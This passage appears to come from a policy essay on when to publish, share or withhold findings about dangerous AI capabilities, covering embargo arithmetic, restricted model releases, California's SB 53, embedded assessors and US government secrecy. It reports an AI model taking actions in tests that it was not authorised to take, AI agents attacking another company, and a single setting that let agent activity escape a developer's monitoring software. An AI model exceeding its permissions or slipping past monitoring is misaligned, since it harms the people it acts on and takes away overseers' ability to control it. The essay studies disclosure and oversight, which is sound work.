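The embargo model can show how much this matters. If the private repair took ten months and immediate publication would have pressured companies into finishing in five, publication would have given adversaries five months to use the weakness. Under secrecy, ten adversaries working independently, each with a 10% chance of finding the weakness in a year, would have had an expected 3.3 months to use it before the repair. Immediate publication would have given adversaries less time than secrecy only if there were more than about 18 of them. The five-month repair and the 10% chance are invented, and the real number of adversaries is unknown.

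Outsiders could have learned much of this on their own in the meantime. The design tools were public, and Horvitz reached the basic idea by asking what they could do with known toxins. The team thought some specialists could repeat the experiment within hours, and it saw little point in keeping the secret from them when deciding whom to tell. Those specialists would still have needed a way to test the designs against the screening software, and a laboratory to find out whether any of the designs worked. A less skilled person would have had trouble much earlier.

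The repair was also incomplete. Microsoft says the patches made screening "significantly more AI-resilient", which means some designs may still get through. An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre said dangerous proteins that nobody has yet created would be harder to anticipate, since the companies' software looks for known ones. This gives the team a reason to keep some of the data restricted after publishing the paper.

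There seems to be no public record of anyone else finding the weakness during those ten months. IBBIS could roughly estimate how common rediscovery was by asking each applicant whether and when they had found the weakness before the paper came out. The answers would miss malicious groups but would show how quickly other legitimate researchers found it.

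## Findings about models that outsiders cannot use

Customers can ask Model K for biological advice even if they can't judge the answer. If the company kept Model K to itself, outsiders couldn't ask it to do anything, even plan a journey, so they couldn't reproduce or rediscover a finding about it. They would have to wait until they could use another model with the same ability.

Companies keep models from outsiders in three situations, which can overlap.

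| State of the model | Who can query it | What everyone else has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Awaiting release | The developer's testers and any evaluators it invites | Usually nothing until the release |
| Internal deployment | The developer's employees, and AI agents working for them | Whatever the developer announces |
| Limited to partners | The developer, its partners and any evaluators it invites | What the developer, partners and evaluators publish |

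Even people with access don't all know the same things. A programmer who uses an unreleased model every day may never see the results of its safety tests. A partner may know which flaws the model found in the partner's own software but not how it did elsewhere.

### How long Mythos Preview was exclusive

Carlini and colleagues had been testing Claude Mythos Preview for about a month when Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations. On 2 June, Anthropic announced access for about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

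AISI also had early access, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from earlier ones. Mythos was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, a law firm's account, points out that AISI had run the same tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos directly with earlier models.

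In May, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The report probably came out on 6 or 13 May, since ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* dates it to a Wednesday a month after the Mythos launch. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a public model of the Mythos class, on 9 June.

| What was exclusive to Anthropic and its chosen users | When this ended | Time since 7 April |
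|---|---|---|
| A model that could finish the 32-step attack | By AISI's May report | Four or five weeks |
| Access to a model of the Mythos class | 9 June | Nine weeks |
| Anthropic's strongest cyber abilities with fewer safeguards | Still restricted on 6 October | At least 26 weeks |

The first row gives the time by which a second company had the ability, but the public may have got it at a different time. A chart caption in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* labels the OpenAI model "GPT-5.5-Cyber", so AISI may have tested a version that ordinary customers couldn't use.

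Fable 5 didn't give everyone the ability either. According to mythos.one, an unofficial website about the models, Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A customer who tried to repeat AISI's test on Fable 5 might therefore have been testing Opus 4.8 for part of it. In October, Anthropic still required security professionals to apply for versions that block fewer requests.

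Mythos Preview was the only model known to have the ability for about a month after the announcement, or two months counting Anthropic's own testing. If open-weight models trailed it by four to seven months, as is usual in cybersecurity, they would reach its April level between August and November 2026.

The matching scores don't prove that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos, because three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI's May report also covered a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least that large would appear about 37% of the time. But the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI pointed out that a model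 can improve substantially without a new release. Outsiders who had read the April report could not have noticed such a change.

These tests were also simulations. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the April version couldn't reliably attack well-defended networks without human help. AISI is building harder tests with active defences.

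Carlini and colleagues wrote that the restricted release was meant to give defenders time to secure important systems before similar models became widely available. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, agreed on the day of the announcement. But Fable 5 came out only nine weeks later, and Anthropic might keep a flaw confidential for 135 days after reporting it. The details of a flaw reported on 7 April could stay secret until 20 August, ten weeks after Fable 5's release. Fable 5's safeguards therefore had to protect software whose owners might not have repaired it yet.

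### OpenAI's account of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In late September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved the release because the model sometimes did things in internal tests that it wasn't authorised to do.

This finding is about what GPT-6.1 Astra tends to do, whereas the AISI result was about what Mythos could do. Without access to the model, the public can't tell whether it exceeded its permissions in one test in a thousand or one in three, or whether it changed a harmless file or broke into another company's computers. Outsiders also can't check whether the tests were unusually strict. A careful company might shelve a model that others would release, so the public can't infer much from the decision alone about how GPT-6.1 Astra compares with models already on sale.

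With Mythos, the public had AISI's results as well as Anthropic's. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the public depends on OpenAI's account of its own tests. OpenAI has reasons to make the problem sound small, since a worrying result could alarm customers and regulators, but it might also benefit from looking cautious. Publishing the number of tests, the failure rate and a general description of the worst cases would let readers judge the decision much better, and it is hard to see how a criminal could use that information.

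### Why a secure secret may protect little

Findings about a model are easiest to keep secret when outsiders can't test it. But outsiders also can't misuse a model they don't have. For example, a criminal who reads that Mythos Preview can take over a simulated network still needs a model that can do it.

In the embargo model, the rate of rediscovery λ is zero while nobody else can use the AI model or one like it. The secret then lasts for the whole embargo, so D equals T and the rule hD > bT becomes h > b. Suppose adversaries who knew the finding would cause harm H a year if they had the AI model, and there is a 2% chance they have stolen it. Then h is 0.02H. If the benefit to defenders is 0.3H a year, publishing does 15 times as much good as harm, even though the finding would have stayed secret for the whole embargo.

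This reasoning works for the headline claim but not for all six parts of a finding. The software flaws that Mythos found are just as useful to someone who has never used Mythos, so h for those raw outputs is the full H. Consistent with this, Anthropic announced the ability but withheld nearly all the flaws. An elicitation method may be useless to outsiders at first, but they can save it for the next model they get. With Mythos, they would have waited nine weeks for a public model of the same class.

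Keeping a finding secret also harms defenders more when outsiders can't use the model. Security teams can test a public model themselves. If they have an even chance of discovering the dangerous capability within six months, a year of secrecy leaves them uninformed for 0.54 years on average. If they can't use the model or one like it, they are uninformed for the full year.

Private briefings can reduce this loss. Project Glasswing's partners learned what Mythos could do by using it, and they maintain software that many other organisations depend on. But a hospital outside the programme still needed someone to tell it that it should install patches faster than usual.

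Some dangers don't involve misuse by outsiders. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, discussed two of them in a study of internal deployment. A company might use a misaligned model, one with goals its developer didn't intend, to help build later models, and then lose control of it. Or a company might use its models to gain a great deal of power without anyone outside noticing. Keeping a finding from criminals prevents neither danger, and both become harder to notice if the finding is kept from everyone.

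### Theft, rivals and early warning

Publishing a finding about an exclusive model can still do harm by making people want to steal the model. In the example above, publicity would have to raise the chance of theft from 2% to 30% for its harm that year to match the benefit to defenders. That seems like a large effect for a headline, but the stakes are also large, because a company can't recover copied weights the way it can cancel a stolen login.

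The risk of theft also grows with the number of organisations that have access. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a login stolen in a given month. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one theft that month is about 5%. With 200, roughly the size of Project Glasswing after June, it is 18%. If publicity doubled the chance for each of those 200, the chance of at least one theft would rise to 33%. These rates are invented, but they show why publicity is riskier for a widely shared model than for one that never leaves the company.

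The most capable thieves may not need a public announcement to learn of a major AI advance. The Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from most of Congress while Soviet spies were reporting on it. A government that already spies on AI companies would probably learn of a major advance before the public did.

Rival companies might respond to a published finding by working faster. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they hadn't trained Mythos specifically for hacking, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Rivals therefore couldn't learn a special training method from the announcement, but they could learn that general progress would lead to the same ability. OpenAI is unlikely to have developed GPT-5.5 from scratch in the month after the announcement, so it was probably already close to that ability, though it might have had time to adapt an existing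 model for cybersecurity.

Early warning lets criminals prepare for the day they get a similar model, perhaps by choosing targets. But a few months' notice is probably worth more to defenders, who usually have more slow work to do, such as replacing old systems and organising faster repairs. Carlini and colleagues expect models like Mythos to help defenders more in the long run but think attackers could have the advantage at first. If so, notice is most valuable while only a few people can use the model.

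### What California requires

California's Senate Bill 53 gives the state some information about internal models without making it public. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, describes four kinds of document that these developers must produce.

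| Document | When it is due | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, including how the developer manages risks from internal use | Reviewed at least once a year | The public, with redactions |
| Transparency report, including a summary of catastrophic-risk tests | By the time a new model is deployed | The public, with redactions |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | State emergency officials who need to know |
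| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | State emergency officials, who may pass it on |

The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Under this definition, Project Glasswing looks like deployment, because the partners used Mythos Preview to search their own software. Giving AISI access for testing or using the model inside Anthropic wouldn't count. OpenAI would therefore not have to publish a transparency report on GPT-6.1 Astra unless it gave the model to outsiders for a purpose other than development or evaluation.

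Legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosure rules, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The state could learn about a dangerous internal model from the quarterly summaries months before the model's release. But the summaries go only to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The clause that allows this doesn't mention the quarterly summaries. A software company that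 needed to prepare for an internal model like Mythos would probably learn nothing from the summaries.

A dangerous test result also isn't a critical safety incident by itself. Most of the incidents the law defines involve actual harm. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. A company that found its internal model could complete the 32-step attack would not have to report that finding as a critical safety incident.

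Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This lets a developer publish a claim about what a model can do while withholding the method. The developer also decides what counts as a trade secret, and readers can't check that decision.

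The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that people can already get in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data. So a developer can discount information because it is already in a library book, but not just because a rival's model also provides it.

The public may not learn much from the safety frameworks themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Many of the commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. The scores cover only what the companies wrote, so some companies may do more in practice.

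### Assessors inside the company

An outside assessor working in the company's offices could check some of what the public has to take on trust. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving independent evaluators much the same access to systems, staff and documents as the company's own risk assessors. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting such evaluators in September 2026.

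METR had already tried this twice. In March one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for weaknesses in the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Changing a single setting made the software misclassify an agent's activity, which could let much of that activity escape monitoring. METR said this flaw would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. METR also found a bug that had left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it less than 24 hours later.

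In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They couldn't query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Even assessors with this kind of access may be unable to repeat a test.

*Embedded Assessments* describes four levels of public disclosure:

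- **Nothing:** the public doesn't learn that an assessment took place.
- **A statement:** the public learns who did the assessment, when and for what purpose, but not what they found.
- **A summary:** assessors publish their main findings, the access they had and their recommendations, with little of the evidence.
- **A detailed report:** assessors also publish their methods, evidence and reasoning.

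The paper recommends a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information, but not findings just because they made it look bad, and the assessors would say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The two trials fell short of this. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the assessment's scope and terms. METR's wider report on AI companies, which included the Anthropic results, left out some context without marking each omission.

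A summary may be enough for a dangerous capability. The assessors could confirm that an internal model had finished a simulated attack and say how many attempts it took, but leave out the prompts and the scaffold. Readers would then have the main claim from someone other than the developer. In a disputed case such as GPT-6.1 Astra, readers would need more detail to judge whether the developer had made the right decision.

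Some agreements might include an exit clause that lets a developer block publication of the findings. Suppose assessors carry out ten assessments and three find serious problems. If developers block two of the three, only one of the eight published reports (12.5%) shows serious problems, when the true rate is 30%. Under the paper's version of the clause, developers would still have to disclose the purpose and dates of each assessment, so readers would know that two reports were missing. Such a clause may persuade more companies to take part, but the paper advises against letting developers block findings.

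Confidential findings may also become public without anyone choosing to publish them. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. The paper suggests that assessors warn the developer of any such order, if the law allows, and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. Assessors could also take fewer documents out of the developer's building.

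If a developer ignores a serious finding, the assessors need someone else to tell. The paper suggests that they report first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to a government agency. Companies may resist that last step while assessments are voluntary. But when no government tester can use the model, a report from the assessors could be the only way for a government to learn of a danger that the company hasn't reported.

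## Deciding what to publish, share or withhold

Testers can share each of a finding's six parts with a different audience. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum proposed guidelines for doing this with biological tests, based on discussions among its member companies.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

Information in the public tier is for everyone. The trusted tier is for government agencies, selected researchers, other AI developers and important suppliers. The private tier is for those who have to deal with the risk, usually the model's developer and sometimes a government agency.

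The table matches these tiers to the six parts. An asterisk means that the tier can depend on the result.

| Part | Where the Forum puts it | Would an outsider with the model reach it soon? |
|---|---|---|
| Headline claim | Public* | Often, if many people try the task |
| Model tested | Public* | Yes, by trying the leading models in turn |
| Tasks | Harmless examples public*, private question sets private | They can write similar ones |
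| Elicitation method | Trusted* | General tricks soon, specialised methods perhaps much later |
| Raw outputs | No entry of their own, but private* if they show how to exploit a specific model | They can get similar ones |
| Check | Analysis method public*, detailed interpretation trusted* | Slowly, if it takes a laboratory |

The Frontier Model Forum lists 18 kinds of information and marks eight with an asterisk. If a model crosses a danger threshold, for example, researchers may choose to publish only an overall risk level.

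Outsiders who test the same model could rediscover most headline claims, which supports putting those claims in the public tier. This argument is weaker for a narrow claim that few people would think to test. The Forum, for example, thinks a finding that confirms a specific new biological threat may be too sensitive to publish.

Its advice about naming the model conflicts when a public model has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risks. One passage tells testers to name any model that is already public, so that outside experts can help fix the problem. Another tells them not to publish the name of a model with such a weakness. If the developer serves the model through an API, the testers can withhold the name until the developer fixes the weakness. With an open-weight model, no fix reaches every copy, and withholding the name may add little delay, because a reader who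 learns that "a leading open model" has the weakness can try the five or six candidates.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that testers could share a specific weakness more widely once the developer has repaired it, or after a preset time such as 12 months. A preset date keeps a temporary restriction from becoming permanent if nobody reviews it. But no single period suits every finding. In the embargo model, the best time to publish is after ln(h/b)/λ years, which equals 12 months only if h/b equals e^λ. This requires the harm to be about 1.1 times the benefit to defenders if there is one adversary with a 10% yearly chance of rediscovery, and about 194 times the benefit if there are fifty such adversaries.

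The experts the Forum consulted disagreed about whether to publish elicitation methods, which the Forum calls model enhancements. Many wanted them made public, but there wasn't enough agreement to put them in the public tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that testers could publish the hours they spent on elicitation and the general principles they used, such as giving the model tools. This fits the evidence on scaffolds, since outsiders soon find general tricks but may take much longer to match a specialised method.

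Some experts also wanted more openness when testers claim that a model *can't* do something. This seems right, because readers can't judge such a claim without knowing how hard the testers tried, and a method that failed is usually less useful to an attacker than one that worked. An attacker could still start from the failed scaffold and improve it.

### Who decides, and what the public learns

STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. It covers what a company's report on a model should disclose, whereas the Forum's tiers cover which readers may see a piece of information. A company could check its report against STREAM and then use the tiers to decide which of the missing details only trusted readers should get.

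Navaie (2026) points out in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that STREAM doesn't cover some earlier stages of research. It doesn't include registering test plans in advance or having an independent team try to break the result. A report could therefore describe a test clearly without showing whether the company had run several tests and picked the most convenient one.

Navaie also addresses who decides to withhold findings, which the Forum's tiers leave open. He proposes that each restriction be reviewed by a committee with at least three members: the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert in the subject. Where the knowledge is proprietary, a company could replace the outside expert with its own safety team, but claims about reducing catastrophic risk would still need a named outside reviewer. For claims that justify releasing a model,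 he wants a standing body that keeps minutes, like the ethics boards that review medical research.

The committee would have to record five things:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it could do
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce the risk
- how much the researchers will release, and to whom
- when, or under what condition, the committee will reconsider

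If any of these is missing, the committee should refuse the restriction. For each restriction it approves, the researchers would publish a log entry listing the type of material withheld, the level of access, the review date and the committee members' names. Anyone could challenge the decision, and at least half of the committee hearing the challenge would have to be new members.

This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants secrecy, and it lets the public count restrictions without seeing what they cover. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found only one that met his test for transparency and none that cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is tiny and he coded it alone, but it suggests that researchers often leave out material for reasons unrelated to danger. A log could help separate those omissions from ones made because of a real hazard.

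However, none of the five items covers how soon outsiders would find the material themselves. Without an estimate of how long secrecy would last, a committee could restrict something highly dangerous that a thousand people will find next week. The estimate would often be a guess, but writing it down would let the committee check it at the review date.

Speed matters too, because the material stays secret while the committee deliberates. If fifty adversaries each have a 10% yearly chance of finding the result, there is a 58% chance that at least one will find it during a two-month review. The log can also create an attention hazard if a group records only alarming findings, so it should also record routine restrictions, such as those that protect unpublished test questions.

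### American secrecy in 2026

The US government withheld much more than any of these schemes would. In June, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to stop publishing its assessments. The halt was supposed to last while agencies carried out a new executive order, Hindustan Times reports. CAISI continued to test models internally.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cybersecurity capabilities, but doesn't mention CAISI. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order also says agencies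 should share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so it doesn't require the silence that followed.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework for these reviews, but it released neither the document nor the measures the testers would use (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but the public didn't learn what the reviewers found.

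Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework and related records, then sued to get them, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) on the group's website. In September the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the framework had been only "very partly" revealed. On 30 October the government withheld another 30 records totaling 60 pages, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July. It cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws and privileged government discussions, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government withheld the records despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses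 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

By 8 November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it still wasn't publishing its research. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that two former officials said CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The White House argues that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that a spokesperson also said the government wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* gives the more specific reason that attackers could use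 detailed tests of hacking ability to measure and improve their own systems. A classified test might also reveal what the NSA knows about breaking into computers.

Concern about information hazards may not have been the only motive. People familiar with the matter told the *Wall Street Journal*, in a story carried by Hindustan Times, that some officials saw the halt as a sign that the national cyber director wanted more say over model testing. So the policy doesn't show that officials considered the rediscovery argument and rejected it, but it can still serve as a test of what secrecy would protect.

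| Information | Can outsiders reach it themselves? | What secrecy could protect |
|---|---|---|
| General scores for released models | Yes, often quickly | Very little |
| Scores for models awaiting release | Not until they get the model or one like it | A short head start for defenders |
| Test tasks | They can write similar ones | Fair testing, and perhaps NSA methods |
| The threshold for a "covered" model | No | Stops developers from aiming just below it |
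| Names of trusted partners | Not reliably | Makes it harder for thieves to pick a target |
| Criteria for choosing partners | No | Hard to see what |

The government's case for secrecy is weakest for general scores of released models. In July, a month after CAISI received its instructions, Britain's AI Security Institute published a comparison of open and closed models in cybersecurity, so anyone could learn roughly how good the leading models were at hacking. CAISI's silence may still have protected the results of tests on versions without safeguards, which ordinary customers couldn't repeat. It could also have protected specialised methods, but CAISI could have withheld those and continued to publish scores.

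Unlike a model's capabilities, the threshold, the list of partners and the criteria are choices made by officials, so outsiders cannot discover them by testing the model. The risk of rediscovery is therefore no reason to publish them. The case for publishing has to rest on accountability, and it is strongest for the criteria, which would be of little use to a thief.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar distinction. It accepts that the government should withhold details that could help someone carry out an attack. But it sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one, because without them outsiders can't tell whether a company passed on merit or through political connections. Publishing an exact numerical threshold might still let developers train a model to score just below it, so the government could publish the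 general definition without the number.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch its mistakes. It proposes that research centres that already do classified work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the standard, and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners. Outside experts could then find a badly designed test without the test being made public, though far fewer people could examine it than if it were published.

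Secrecy also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive details about models in government systems could make those systems a target. Anyone who stole the withheld reports would have full findings that defenders had never seen.

Campus Technology says the framework reportedly leaves out open models. This omission matters a great deal before a model is released, when a government test could still lead the developer to withhold the weights. It makes little difference afterward, since the government can download the model and test it without asking anyone.

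Some results from CAISI's work still came out. In October Scale AI published scores from DualChem, a set of 600 questions it had developed with the centre about chemistry that people could use for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that about 30 leading models answered roughly half the questions correctly, and that the best reached about 67%. Scale AI kept the questions private so that developers couldn't train their models on them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends a similar approach, and this case shows that a government partnership can publish scores in a sensitive field while withholding the questions.

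### One finding, part by part

Suppose testers discover that Model K can find trains a passenger could ride without meeting a ticket inspector. They listed 100 trips on a real railway, built software that searches timetables and staff rosters, and asked Model K for a route for each trip. Then they bought tickets, rode every route and noted whether an inspector appeared. They met no inspector on 70 of the 100 trips.

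Model K is available only through an API, and its developer has trained it to refuse such requests. The testers used a helpful-only version. They have already told the developer and the railway company about their findings, and now have to decide whether to publish, share or withhold each part for the next year.

The embargo rule from earlier says to withhold a part if hD > bT. Here T is one year, so the testers compare hD with b. All of the following values are assumptions:

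- λ is the yearly rate at which fare dodgers get the part, or something just as useful, on their own.
- h is what the railway would lose in a year if fare dodgers had it, in thousands of pounds.
- b is what publishing it would save in a year, beyond what the private warnings already save, also in thousands of pounds. Most of this comes from other railways that the testers haven't contacted.

| Part | h | b | hD with API access only | hD with open weights | Decision for the year |
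|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline score | 10 | 20 | 4.3 (λ = 2) | 1.0 (λ = 10) | Publish in both cases |
| Task set | 10 | 5 | 3.2 (λ = 3) | 3.2 (λ = 3) | Publish in both cases |
| Elicitation method | 100 | 30 | 90.6 (λ = 0.2) | 19.9 (λ = 5) | Withhold, but publish if the weights are out |
| Marked outputs | 200 | 10 | 195.1 (λ = 0.05) | 157.4 (λ = 0.5) | Withhold in both cases |

The headline score is the simplest case. Publishing it does more good than harm, so the testers should publish it even if nobody else would ever discover it.

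But publishing the score could help fare dodgers find the method and the marked outputs. Without that effect, publication would bring a net gain of about £15,700. If it doubled the rate at which fare dodgers found them, the gain would fall to about £2,700. If it tripled the rate, publication would bring a net loss of about £9,100, and the testers should withhold the score too.

Releasing the weights makes no difference to the task set, because anyone can write a list of trips without Model K. The rule favours publishing the task set by about £1,800. But if the trips end up in the training data of Model K's successor, the testers will need new ones. If those cost £4,000 to write, the testers should keep most of the trips private and publish a few examples.

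The decision about the elicitation method changes if the developer releases the weights. With API access only, fare dodgers have to get past Model K's refusals before they can develop a method. With the weights, they can remove the refusals, try many scaffolds and share what works. The time the method can be expected to stay secret during the year falls from 0.91 years to 0.20 years, so a year's embargo is no longer worthwhile, though a shorter one still is. The best time to publish is about twelve and a half weeks after the weights are released, compared with about six years if they are never released.

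This assumes that h stays at £100,000. But open weights also let more people use the method once they know it, so the harm from publishing could rise. If h rose above about £151,000, a year's embargo would be worthwhile again. At £300,000, it would be best to publish after about 24 weeks. Anyone who argues for publishing because a model's weights are available therefore has to consider both how many people could find the method and how many could now use it.

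The marked outputs are a list of routes that shows whether the testers met an inspector on each one. Fare dodgers who have the weights can produce thousands of possible routes, but they have to ride the trains to find out which ones work, so λ stays low. The testers should withhold the list for the year unless λ is above about 20, in which case fare dodgers would typically have an equally good list within three weeks.

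A repair could change this quickly. Suppose the railway moves its inspectors after three months. The list no longer helps anyone travel free, so h drops to almost nothing and the testers can publish the list, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests for weaknesses that a developer has fixed. The method is still dangerous, because Model K can use it to look for new gaps. The list, which was the most harmful part at first, could therefore be safe to publish years before the method.

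The testers could also share the withheld parts with a few people. Suppose they want to send the method to ten other railways, and each has about a 1% chance of leaking it to fare dodgers in a year. While Model K is available only through the API, sharing the method would raise λ from 0.2 to about 0.3 and add about £4,200 in expected losses. The testers should share it if the ten railways would together save more than that. Sending them the marked outputs at the same risk would add about £9,400. The list covers only one company's trains, so the other railways would learn little from it, and the testers should give it only to that company.
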